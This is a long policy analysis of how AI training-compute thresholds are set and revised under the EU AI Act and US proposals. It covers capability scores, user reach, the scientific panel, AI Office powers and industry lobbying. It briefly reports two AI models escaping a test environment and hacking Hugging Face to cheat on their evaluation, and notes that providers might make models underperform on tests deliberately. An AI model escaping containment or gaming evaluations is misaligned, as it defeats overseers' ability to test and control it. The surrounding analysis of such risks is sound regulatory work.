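A dynamic threshold follows the frontier automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run is 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a developer then reveals a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold jumps to 2 × 10^26, and every model between the two thresholds drops out, perhaps including several of the developer's own. Without lying, a developer can raise the threshold by announcing its largest run, or keep smaller rivals under the heavier duties by staying silent about it. The paper also suggests basing the threshold on the trend across many large runs, which would weaken the effect of any single announcement.

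In periodic reviews, officials consult industry and technical experts at set intervals, such as every six or twelve months. Companies know the dates in advance, so they can schedule training runs around them and publish results that help their case just before. A fixed calendar may also respond too slowly to a breakthrough between reviews.

Under ongoing assessment, a permanent expert body watches the field and proposes a change whenever the evidence justifies one. A company could try to trigger a change at a time that suits it, for instance by disclosing the abilities of a model it never intends to release. Providers would also be less certain about their future duties.

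Erben and colleagues lean toward ongoing assessment because permanent staff build up expertise and, they think, continuous monitoring would catch trends that occasional reviews miss. Their summary differs slightly, recommending that the enforcement authority hold reviews twice a year, with the option to call one early. A permanent body could run such reviews, and regulators could publish projected ranges for the threshold so that companies can plan.

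Companies supply the compute figures themselves, and no calendar solves that problem. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a provider's two compute estimates with each other and with its energy use, asking cloud companies for their records, and protecting whistleblowers. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by up to twofold, so a smaller understatement would be hard to catch. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU officials have little power to demand records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute.

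### Testing ability directly

A regulator could measure what models can do instead of counting operations. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's score.

They ran 33 models through four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, and the authors treat this combination as general ability. It accounted for 69% of the variation between models. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

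score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Llama 3.1 405B got 0.732, 0.359, 0.452 and 0.829 on the four tests, which gives a score of about 0.52. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. By that threshold, Llama 3.1 405B lacks high-impact capabilities, although its training used almost four times the compute at which the EU presumes a model has them.

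Judged by capability, the compute threshold seems to have missed a stronger model than the one it caught. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, well above the line, but DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta. If the chips ran about as fast and for about as long as Meta's, they performed roughly 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold.

The paper presents these results as a demonstration and warns against treating them as final. Another DeepSeek model, R1, scored −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The ranking was still fairly stable. Dropping any one benchmark gave an order that had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order.

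The choice of reference model matters more. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two scored at least as high as OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator because they see it as a matter of law, policy and risk. By July 2025 they thought o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. A company could still lobby over the reference model even if it could not dispute the arithmetic.

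A score has other weaknesses as a legal trigger. Unlike training compute, it gives a regulator no early warning. A provider could also make its model underperform on purpose, or run the tests carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that a poor score would hurt the provider's reputation with customers, and that if the regulator gets a much better score using the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks. HumanEval may already have stopped distinguishing between the best models by May 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the tests, the reference model and the instructions every six months.

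### Counting users

A model can do widespread harm without being especially capable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot with a political slant. A single conversation may barely affect one user, but millions could shift public opinion. The paper describes such harms as less severe than the worst that a frontier model might cause, but almost certain to be happening already.

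Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Each month, companies that offer access to models would report how many people used each one through websites and apps, and how many through developer APIs. Officials would add up the figures across companies. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting cut-off to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. Reach would count toward a finding of systemic risk only for models with millions of users.

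Someone who uses a model through two services would count as two users, while a software developer whose app serves thousands of people might count as one. Public substitutes such as download figures are worse, because they don't show who uses a model in a given month. Nobody outside the companies knows how many users each model has in the EU, so Röttger and colleagues would collect reports from the companies for several months before setting any cut-off. The researchers leave open whether the AI Act allows officials to demand such reports.

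The proposal changes what "catching too little" means. A regulator concerned only with weapons and cyberattacks could safely ignore an ordinary model with 50 million users, but one concerned with bias could not.

### What would prove the threshold wrong

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that high capability does not always mean high risk. A model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and a very capable one may be hard to misuse. To judge a threshold by risk, a regulator has to compare where each model falls relative to the threshold with how it performs on safety tests. The table makes this comparison for 100 hypothetical models.

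| | Tests find a dangerous capability | Tests find none |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 10 models, rightly covered | 30 models, covered needlessly |
| 10^25 operations or fewer | 3 models, missed | 57 models, rightly left out |

Three-quarters of the models covered here do not warrant the duties, and the threshold misses 3 of the 13 dangerous models. Suppose that a threshold of 10^26 would cover only 12 models, 8 of them dangerous. The number covered needlessly would fall from 30 to 4, but the number of dangerous models missed would rise from 3 to 5. Raising the threshold would therefore spare 26 harmless models but miss two more dangerous ones, which would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does less than 13 times as much harm as burdening a harmless one. Scientists can estimate these numbers, but how to weigh the two harms is a political choice.

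Showing that a threshold catches too many models takes many tests. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations of the models above it consistently found minimal risk. If a regulator tests ten randomly chosen models between 10^25 and 10^26 and finds no danger, the true share of dangerous models in that range could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After thirty clean results, it could be as high as about 10%.

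The tests must also be able to detect danger. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity tests as fairly mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of human control as at an early stage. A clean result on these early-stage tests is weak evidence that a model is safe. Officials could check a test by running it on a model already known to be dangerous. They should also test models with their safeguards switched off, because a provider may have added those safeguards to comply with the law. If so, a low-risk result with the safeguards on would show that the legal duties work, and would be a poor reason to remove them.

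Showing that a threshold catches too little takes less evidence. One model below the threshold that gives substantial help with a serious attack is enough, but it doesn't prove that the threshold should be lowered. Erben and colleagues would rather have the Commission designate such a model individually and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower threshold could bring in many old and harmless models. The case for lowering it becomes strong when dangerous models keep appearing below it and the Commission can't designate them individually fast enough.

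To find strong models that a threshold misses, officials have to run their own tests. Vanschoren suggests starting with cheap ability tests for every general-purpose model, then running expensive safety tests on the strong ones and on those meant for sensitive uses such as medicine. Distilled models and models that work much longer on each answer are among the first to check. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that making up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer.

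### Hooker's objections

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds as a way of governing AI. Erben and colleagues reply to five of her objections.

Hooker argued that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to ability, since small models often beat larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept that small models will catch up and rely on the Commission's power to designate them individually. This is a fair defence of the law as a whole, but that power helps only if the Commission finds out about the models in time.

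She also argued that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. The authors reply that covering the top few models is a simple and defensible principle. This principle explains why the threshold should move, but science alone cannot determine the number, because how many models to cover depends on the market and the regulator's budget.

There is a stronger reply to Hooker's complaint that the rules ignore technical complications such as newer model designs. The hardware method gives a usable figure for almost any design, and the study includes rules for many of the difficult cases.

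The least convincing reply concerns better data and training techniques, which raise ability without adding compute. Erben and colleagues say that adjustments to the threshold should reflect such gains, but elsewhere in the study they would avoid lowering it in response to them, because they want it to follow the largest models. A regulator that adopts their framework should expect the threshold to miss efficient models and should set aside resources to find them by other means.

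Hooker's last objection was that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Erben and colleagues agree and propose ongoing assessment, which Article 51(3) would allow.

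## The AI Act's scientific panel and the AI Office

Erben and colleagues wanted a permanent expert body to monitor the field and propose a new threshold whenever the evidence justified one. The EU now has a scientific panel that could do much of that work. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can advise on which models pose systemic risk, send the AI Office a formal warning about a particular model, and ask it to obtain confidential data from a provider. It cannot change the 10^25 threshold itself, and its advice is not binding.

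Two months later the AI Office gained legal powers to demand documents and test models. The two bodies could collect most of the evidence needed for a revision. But the office has few staff, and the panel has spent its first months on other subjects.

### Who the members are

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area but not to the EU. It may appoint none from a country if there is no suitable applicant or if appointing one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of these 30 countries.

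The European Commission's published list of panel members includes 49 nationals of EU or European Economic Area countries, one more than the minimum. All 27 EU member states have at least one national on the panel, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. The other 11 members are two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

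The members' nationalities do not always show where they work. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined the panel. Cambridge is outside the EU, but all five count toward the European quota because they are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. Five of the 60 seats is a lot for one centre, and a critic could reasonably ask whether the members' views are as varied as their nationalities. The Commission says it looked for top-tier expertise and considered geography and gender, preferring the underrepresented gender when two candidates were equally qualified. It does not mention spreading the seats among institutions.

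Most panel members work at universities, and the rest in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio, who supported revising the threshold in 2025, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a capability score. If the AI Office asked the panel whether such a score should supplement the compute threshold, Hobbhahn could be judging his own idea. The Commission must consider possible conflicts of interest when it assigns members to a task.

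The rules exclude from the panel anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one. The people who know most about unreleased models therefore cannot serve, and the panel has to get their knowledge in other ways.

To apply, candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). One of these is "compute measurements and thresholds", which includes ways of measuring training compute and checking providers' claims about it. The others are:

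- testing what models can do;
- assessing risk;
- technical safeguards;
- misuse, for example to make weapons or manipulate people;
- cyberattacks;
- providers' own security;
- dangers that arise from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or loss of control.

The Commission says the scientific panel's expertise covers compute measurement, but no rule reserves seats for specialists in it. Erben, Negele and Heim, who wrote the most detailed study of the EU threshold, are not members.

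### What the panel can do

Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the panel advises and supports the AI Office. It gives advice on classifying models, including which ones pose systemic risk, and helps develop tests, benchmarks and templates. It also helps national authorities that ask for support, if the AI Office agrees that the request is necessary and proportionate. Three of its tools matter for a threshold:

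| Tool | Who must agree | What the AI Office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or recommendation | Left to the panel's own rules of procedure | Publish it, apart from confidential material |
| Request for a provider's data | The member leading the task, plus at least a third of the panel (20 of 60) | Decide within two weeks; give reasons if it refuses |
| Qualified alert about a model | A majority of all members (31 of 60) | Decide within two weeks; it may close the alert |

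A request for data starts with the rapporteur, the panel member the Commission has chosen to lead a task. The rapporteur must show that the task would fail without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the provider's trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission can ask the provider for the data. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the data, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the data behind it.

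The panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, and the Commission chooses who works on each task after consulting the chair. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office requested. Members who investigate a model on their own initiative are not paid.

Companies can still present their views to the panel openly. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside interests. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

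### A qualified alert, from suspicion to decision

Suppose a company trains a model by distillation with 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, and several panel members find that the model substantially helps hackers break into company networks.

Members of the scientific panel can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The first ground fits a distilled model better, because such a model can be dangerous without matching the most advanced ones. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard of proof than a regulator would need to justify a new threshold.

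The members then write the alert, which must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons. At least 31 members must support it, regardless of how many vote. The panel may write a silence procedure into its rules. Such procedures usually treat members who do not object as agreeing, so using one for alerts would make the majority much easier to reach.

The panel sends its alert through a secure system, and the AI Office has two weeks from when the alert is complete to decide whether to act. The office can ask for more information. The regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing a data request. If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission.

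Recital 163, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90, however, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. A recital does not override an article, so the panel can force a prompt decision but not an investigation.

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk. The provider would then owe the heavier duties even though its model is below 10^25. The two-week deadline does not cover the designation decision, and the regulation sets no other time limit for it.

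### The panel's part in changing 10^25

The Commission can legally change the threshold without consulting the panel. Article 68 and the implementing regulation do not mention amendments to the 10^25 figure, and for a delegated act the Commission must instead consult experts designated by the member states. The panel's formal role in a revision comes from its general task of advising on the classification of models with systemic risk. The Commission probably expects the panel to advise on the threshold as well, since it asked for experts on thresholds.

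An opinion from the panel would not bind the Commission, Parliament, the Council or any provider, but it would carry weight in court. Judges would probably apply the *Pfizer* ruling and expect the Commission to answer the opinion with equally good science. That protection applies only if an opinion exists, and a Commission that expected unwelcome advice could avoid asking for it.

The regulation lets panel members take up the panel's tasks on their own initiative. They could write an opinion recommending that the Commission keep the 10^25 threshold or raise it. The secretariat would have to publish the opinion, apart from confidential material, and the Commission would find it hard to ignore when drafting a delegated act.

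Qualified alerts could also provide evidence for lowering the threshold, because they can cover models below 10^25, while providers' notices cover only models above it. Several well-founded alerts about models between 10^24 and 10^25, for example, would suggest that the threshold misses dangerous models. The panel has no equivalent way to report that a model above the threshold is harmless, so it would have to make that case in an ordinary opinion.

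### Documents and access to models

The AI Office has been able to compel evidence itself since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to check its compliance. The documentation must include the computation used in training, so officials can use it to collect compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold. However, providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare it. Stan reports that the Commission can fine a provider simply for refusing an information request.

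The Commission may use these requests to get what it needs to assess compliance, and a question meant only to help set the threshold does not fit that purpose well. Article 91 also allows requests for information the panel needs for its tasks, including its advice on classification. If the Commission wanted to compel data for a revision, it might be legally safer to ask the panel for an opinion and then back the panel's request for data.

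Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the Board. The Office can require access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or by other technical means, including the source code. It may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing. If this testing could affect a panel member's impartiality on a task for the panel, the Commission must give that task to someone else.

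The AI Office can use this power either to check compliance when a provider's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks from models already in the systemic-risk class. The distilled model in the example is not in that class, so the office could not investigate it on the second ground until the Commission had designated it. Officials can still test the model as any customer could, by paying for access or downloading it, but they would see its abilities with the provider's safeguards in place unless the provider had published the model's parameters.

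The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal tests and precautions before demanding access, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the office finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to reduce that risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases that end in a settlement without a finding of guilt. A case that ends this way may reduce the risk but leave less public evidence about the model than a full evaluation would.

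### What the two bodies have done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the EU, so this account comes from the providers' side. Mätzler also reports that the office appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These channels may give the office evidence that providers would not volunteer.

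An incident in July changed the priorities of both the scientific panel and the AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited an unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation.

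The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how well humans can monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Helping to decide what officials asked is the panel's clearest influence on the evidence so far, although the companies still supply the answers.

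The AI Act may not fully cover models before their release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Act's application to the Hugging Face breach was unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Act's coverage of models that escape their test environment as an open question. Stan, however, wrote in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The answer matters for the threshold as well as for safety, because unreleased models show how far the frontier has moved. If the exemption covers them, the AI Office may have to rely on what developers choose to tell it.

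The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and discussed the scope of its initial work. The Commission's list of topics includes evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social harms, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not compute thresholds. The work could still help with a revision, because better tests for dangerous abilities would show which models a threshold should cover. The Commission also invited members to propose topics, so the threshold may come up later.

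The Commission's accounts of these meetings mention no qualified alert and no opinion on classification. That is weak evidence that the panel has sent no alert, because the transparency rules do not explicitly require the secretariat to announce one.

### Staff

Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. According to Uuk, the *New York Times* counted about 40 in the AI Office's safety unit by late September. The two figures probably describe much the same group. If 30 models were above the threshold, 40 people would be about 1.3 per model, before allowing for managers, lawyers or work on models below the threshold.

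Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter on verification, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. From a base of 40, that means adding about 30 people a year for four years. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, and its figure may cover jobs outside the safety unit, so the gap is not simply 120 posts. Other critics also doubt the office is strong enough. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like. According to the *New York Times* report, limited staff and money are holding enforcement back.

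The panel adds expertise but cannot replace full-time staff, since its members have other jobs and the Commission pays them by the task. Hiring outside testers would help, but Christoph considers independent people who can evaluate the strongest models even scarcer than the office's own staff. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence such testers need, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

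A shortage of testers limits what the Commission can prove about the threshold. Testing even thirty models between 10^25 and 10^26, and then looking for dangerous models below 10^25, would take time from the few dozen people now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

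## What companies ask for when a threshold is under review

The AI Office has too few testers to examine every model near the threshold, so much of what officials hear about where to set it comes from the companies it affects. Some of these companies' requests are public. On 23 June 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry in Berlin a short paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asking for a tenfold increase in the EU threshold. Microsoft also wanted changes to how developers count operations, which would have exempted more models without raising the threshold.

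### Microsoft's paper to Berlin

Anyone can read the paper through Germany's public lobby register. Microsoft's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists seven papers on the AI Act that the company sent to federal ministries between December 2024 and October 2025.

The Commission was then writing its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. It had invited comments by 22 May, according to the consultation text that Open Future (2025) reproduces. Much of the paper reads like an answer to a consultation question, so Microsoft was probably giving the German government arguments it had already made to the Commission. Five weeks later, Bertuzzi reported that Germany and France wanted a higher threshold. The timing doesn't show that Microsoft persuaded anyone, since German officials may already have held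 that view.

Microsoft argued for 10^26 in two sentences. It said the current threshold is blunt and may cover less capable models than lawmakers intended. It urged the Commission to raise the threshold by delegated act, ideally before 2 August 2025, when the duties for providers began. That date was less than six weeks away, and Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to such an act. It was realistic only if the Commission acted almost at once and both institutions waived their right to object.

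The paper contains no test results, model counts or forecasts to support 10^26. Microsoft was better placed than most to supply them, because it trains models itself and sells access to other companies' models.

Microsoft also wanted a capability test as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold. It considers direct tests of ability the best measure, but concedes that benchmarks go out of date too quickly to rely on alone. The word "optional" suggests that the provider would choose which test applies, in which case the alternative could only reduce the number of covered models. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds only the compute threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 probably exceeds only Hobbhahn and colleagues' example capability threshold. Meta would therefore choose the capability test and DeepSeek the compute test, and the heavier duties would apply to neither model, whereas they would apply to both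 if exceeding either threshold were enough.

### Counting rules as a second threshold

Microsoft asked the Commission to drop two items from the operation count. One is the computation developers use to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by another AI model. The other is the computation used to train an existing model, called the base model, when a company modifies it. The Commission's draft would have added the base model's operations to those the modifier used.

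Take two invented models and keep the threshold at 10^25:

| Model | Count everything | Leave out synthetic data | Leave out the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6 × 10^24 operations of training, on data that took 5 × 10^24 to generate | 1.1 × 10^25, above | 6 × 10^24, below | 1.1 × 10^25, above |
| B: a base model of 9 × 10^24, which another company modifies with 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25, above | 1.1 × 10^25, above | 2 × 10^24, below |

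Together, Microsoft's two rules would release both models. Raising the threshold to 1.2 × 10^25 and counting everything would do the same.

More generally, if a rule excludes a share *s* of a model's operations, a threshold *T* is equivalent to a threshold of *T* / (1 − *s*) on the full total. For a threshold of 10^25, excluding half the operations raises the effective threshold to 2 × 10^25, and excluding nine-tenths raises it to 10^26, the number Microsoft openly asked for.

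Changing the threshold number takes a delegated act, but the detailed counting rules are in non-binding guidelines, which the Commission can update when technology changes. The call to count synthetic data appears only in a recital.

Microsoft's reasons for the two changes vary in quality. On synthetic data, it argues that developers rarely use everything they generate and cannot work out how much computation went into the part they kept. That is a fair objection to requiring an exact figure, but it supports estimating the computation more than it supports counting none of it. The exemption would also help distillation, because developers can make a small model imitate a large one by training it on text the large one has written. A developer could then use a great deal of computation to generate that text and report only the computation used to train the small model.

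The argument about modified models is stronger. Suppose a small firm takes a base model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and refines it with another 2 × 10^23. The total is 1.01 × 10^25, so the firm becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model after adding 2% to the computation. It may not know this, because under the draft code of practice the original developer would disclose its operation count only to authorities. Microsoft adds that a modifier might skip a small safety improvement to stay below the threshold. But if operations were not added up across companies, a model could pass through several of them, each contributing a few 10^24 operations, and exceed 10^25 without any company being counted as reaching it. The AI Office can obtain the base model's figure, so it could solve much of the information problem by privately telling modifiers how near they are to the threshold.

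A less visible request concerns models derived from one that already meets the heavier duties. The draft code of practice excused a company from repeating the safety work if, among other conditions, the new model scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general ability. Microsoft wanted to require this only in "a majority of relevant categories", and suggested six categories. A derived model could then beat the original at acting autonomously and at software engineering, two abilities useful in a cyberattack, and still pass by scoring no higher in the other four. The draft's remaining conditions, including that the change should not be expected to increase general capabilities, would limit this risk, but they rely more on the company's own judgement than a benchmark score does.

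### What self-interest predicts

A company's distance from the threshold suggests what it will ask for:

| Company | On the number | On the counting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | Raise it, or allow exemptions | Leave out as much as possible |
| Just below it | Raise it, or at least never lower it | Leave out as much as possible, since the next model may cross |
| Far above it | Little effect on its own duties; a lower number would burden rivals | Little effect; what the duties contain matters more |
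| Builds on others' models | Raise it, unless duties on suppliers bring useful information | Leave out the base model |

Microsoft fits more than one row. Because it modifies models, it wanted the base model left out. Because it also runs a platform where customers use other developers' models, it wanted contracts to settle who counts as the provider, with the original developer carrying the duties by default. It also asked the Commission to treat licences such as MIT and Apache as open-source, and Llama 4's licence as too restrictive to qualify. Meta, the competitor that owns Llama, would then lose an exemption from some of the lighter duties.

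Other replies to the EU consultation came from companies that mostly use or adapt models. BSA (2025), the trade association for business software, objected to a "rigid" compute threshold and warned that it might misidentify which companies the law covers. BSA says its submission also called for proportionate rules for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. These positions match the prediction in the last row of the table.

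*BSA Submits Comments on EU Commission's GPAI Guidelines* (Pollet, 2025) reports that BSA called the threshold rigid but also said that constantly revising it would be difficult for companies. These complaints are hard to reconcile. BSA proposed a flexible approach based on risk, but under that approach a company can't tell in advance whether the heavier duties apply, which is the uncertainty BSA objected to.

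The consultation did end with a higher number for a different threshold, the one in the guidelines for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22 operations, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, and the final version of 18 July used 10^23, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission raised this threshold tenfold within three months of asking for comments, while the 10^25 threshold did not change. Companies did not necessarily cause the increase, because a threshold that covered thousands of modest models would have burdened the AI Office too. But the increase suggests that companies get a quicker response on rules in guidelines than on numbers in the law, which makes counting rules an attractive target.

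### Narrowing California's bill

In California, opponents of SB 53 objected to the power to revise the threshold as well as the threshold itself. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue figure that defines a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers.

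The higher revenue figure immediately helps companies earning between $100 million and $500 million. Removing the power to adjust the definition helps companies that are safely outside it but fear that an official will later extend it. Wider coverage now requires a new law, and a company has more opportunities to stop a bill than a regulation. The committee does not identify which opponents asked for which change, so the amendments fit the predictions for firms near the threshold but do not show that any particular firm acted as predicted.

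### A large developer asks for a lower number

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is far above every current threshold, has asked for wider coverage. When it endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", but Anthropic warned that some powerful models might escape. In June 2026 it went further. Anthropic (2026) proposed that US federal rules apply to developers that meet two tests:

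- they develop models that require more than 10^25 operations to train;
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academics and civil society. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually need less computation, and suggests adding a capability threshold over time.

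The proposal covers more models than California's law but not always more companies. Four invented developers show the difference:

| Developer | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue, $300 million on research | Basic transparency report | No duties |
| Software company: 3 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion AI revenue | No duties | Full duties |
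| New laboratory with no product: 2 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion on research | Basic transparency report | Full duties |
| Leading developer: 10^27 operations, $10 billion AI revenue | Full duties | Full duties |

Anthropic has become more generous to small companies over time. In 2025 it proposed a federal transparency law with cut-offs of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. It has since raised the revenue figure to $500 million, the level California adopted.

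Anthropic's plan would place no duties on a small start-up, however much computation it used, which complicates the theory that a leading company wants a low threshold in order to burden its rivals. The new duties would fall on large companies training mid-sized models and on well-funded laboratories that have not yet sold much. WIRED reported that Anthropic's head of state policy found it hard to imagine a start-up meeting the $500 million revenue threshold. The magazine thought a few promising ones arguably could, given how much money it now takes to build a competitive model.

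Anthropic also gives up less than it seems to. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of models above 10^25 operations to meet rules on testing, security and incident reporting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Anthropic's chief executive described in a September post about slowing AI development was already binding there. A company that complies with the European rules would spend fairly little to meet an American rule at the same threshold, while a rival that sells only in the United States would bear the full cost.

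Neither motive shows whether 10^25 is the right number for the United States. Anthropic defends it as a judgement about how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, whereas Microsoft complained that it catches less capable models than lawmakers intended. These arguments follow the two readings of the EU's definition, and both numbers could be right for their purpose. The companies have access to far better data than most regulators, but they recommended numbers ten times apart and neither published data to support its recommendation.

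### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill put the June proposals into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The draft classes models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which relies on a post by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration.

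Sacks opposes that number, arguing that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. It also reports his argument, an application of Stigler's theory, that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms.

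If the bill keeps the June tests of company size, most small firms face little risk of being covered for now. The word "eventually" makes the objection more serious, because as computation gets cheaper, 10^25 operations will exclude fewer and fewer companies, and exclusion will depend almost entirely on the tests of revenue and research spending. Sacks's argument supports reviewing the threshold regularly at least as well as it supports raising it.

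The draft's second threshold caused more anger among safety advocates. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court and that no other agency could suspend a model.

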